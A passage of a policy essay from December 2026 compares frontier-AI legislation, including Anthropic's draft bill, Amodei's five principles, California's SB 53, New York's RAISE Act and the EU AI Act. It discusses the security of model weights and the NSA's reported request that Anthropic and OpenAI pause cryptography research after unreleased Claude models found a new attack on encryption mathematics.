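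Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, conceded that the wording on state laws needed work. He defended a meaningful burden of proof because the power to halt a model is substantial and could be abused. In the statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, he also said the new power would not replace export controls. If so, the draft would give Anthropic little protection from another order like the one in June, because officials who expected to lose in court could send an export letter instead.

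A power to block models would also do little against theft. By the time Commerce could show a judge that a stolen model posed an imminent danger, an order against its developer would not affect the thief. Duties that apply before anything goes wrong matter more for protecting weights, but they received little attention in the dispute over the draft.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

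Six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed stronger legislation. His five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and slower progress at the frontier. VandeHei and Allen report that a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits.

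None of the five principles deals specifically with protecting weights. The ninety-day waiting period would make that protection more important, because a thief who stole a new model could use it for research immediately while its developer waited. The wait is also almost as long as the lag Raschka measured between the best open-weight and closed models on 3 December. Developers could still sell a model during the wait, so they would not necessarily lose ninety days of their lead, but foreign rivals could keep working during that time.

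Amodei's answer is to restrict rivals' access to hardware. He wants the United States to maintain its export controls, and he backs three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. He would use a safety law to govern what American laboratories do with their models, and export law to govern what Chinese laboratories can buy.

David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. He argued that big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sold a single family of models, but that the plan could not work for the many small custom models businesses use.

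A law with the thresholds in Anthropic's June framework would exempt most of those models and the start-ups that make them. Sacks's point about fixed costs still applies to a company just above the threshold. If strong security cost $200 million a year, it would take 40% of a developer's revenue at $500 million a year, but only 1% at $20 billion. Exempting small developers also carries risks. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and modify, and a small developer may be able to distil a dangerous ability from a larger model. A law could reduce the burden by basing the required security on what a model can do and helping smaller companies pay for it.

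Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. On the same day, however, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for laboratories to prove their safeguards before each new threshold. Stanton expects the politics to change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

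The table compares the laws and proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law or proposal | Status | Security of weights | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Company describes its own security and has to follow the description | None; fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar to California | None; fines |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; signing the code is voluntary | Must be adequate; the code covers non-state attackers and insiders and lists measures | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
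| Anthropic's draft bill | Circulated in Congress; Anthropic plans to revise it | June framework: protection scaled to the consequences, regular testing, reports of theft | Commerce has to persuade a federal court of an imminent catastrophe |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Weaker than Anthropic's draft, in Hashim's view | Stronger than in Anthropic's draft, in Hashim's view |
| Amodei's proposals | Outline for legislation | No separate principle | Government could block training or release |

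### The cryptography findings

A case from the same week shows how far voluntary restraint can go. According to VandeHei and Allen, Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. The attack would need impractical computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group.

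The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research. It reportedly wanted any further work left to a small team in contact with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

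The companies' first response is good evidence for relying on them. They told the government about the weaknesses and limited who could see the details, though no law written for such AI findings appears to have required either step. Anthropic's policy would not have required these steps either, because it has no threshold for cyberattacks.

But restricting the findings only works if the models that produced them stay secure. A thief who took the weights of an unreleased model could run it without the new safeguards and ask it to look for the same attack. The companies might also have to keep the findings from their own staff, because the outline of an attack can fit in a short email. Limits on outgoing data that would slow the theft of a terabyte of weights would not catch an email that small.

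It is harder to decide whether the research should continue, and so far the companies have made that decision themselves. They have a commercial interest in continuing, and the NSA may have its own reasons to keep a weakness secret. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. A pause would give defenders less time to replace vulnerable systems if a rival is likely to find the same attack soon. But a short pause would do defenders less harm, and might prevent a leak, if the discovery depends on models that only two companies have.

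Export law would not settle this well, because it isn't designed to stop Americans from doing research at home. The other emergency laws that Christakis examined look no more suitable. A better procedure would let someone with no stake in the outcome see the findings, hear from both the companies and the NSA, and set a date for publishing the findings.

### Who has to do what

On its own, a company can do the work that requires knowledge of its systems, such as testing its models, deciding which employees need the weights, limiting how fast data leaves and withdrawing a hosted model when something goes wrong. Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 suggests that a single company can also put in place protection designed to stop most criminals. Outside inspectors would make the company's claims easier to believe, but they don't have to run its security.

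Some functions need law, because a careful company can't make a careless one adopt them. These include a minimum level of security for dangerous models, inspections that a company can't cancel, and a duty to report stolen weights promptly, even if nobody has been hurt yet. Only a government can force a developer to stop a release, and it should have to give written reasons and defend the decision before a judge by a fixed date. Protecting against hostile states requires work from both the developer and the government.

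Agreement between states is necessary when one country's restraint achieves little while others continue. Publication is the clearest example, because a US ban on releasing a dangerous model would not stop a Chinese developer from releasing a similar one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. Verification is central to their plan because the parties don't trust one another. The two governments have made only a small start, with a White House initiative, welcomed by Amodei, to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

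Such an agreement would be less useful against theft. Inspectors can look for a large data centre, but a stolen copy of a model fits on a few drives, and no intelligence service is likely to let foreigners search for it. Anthropic's policy would let developers within a credible safety regime stop treating one another as threats to their weights. Rival states would need far more trust to do the same than to agree on a limit on training runs that both could verify.
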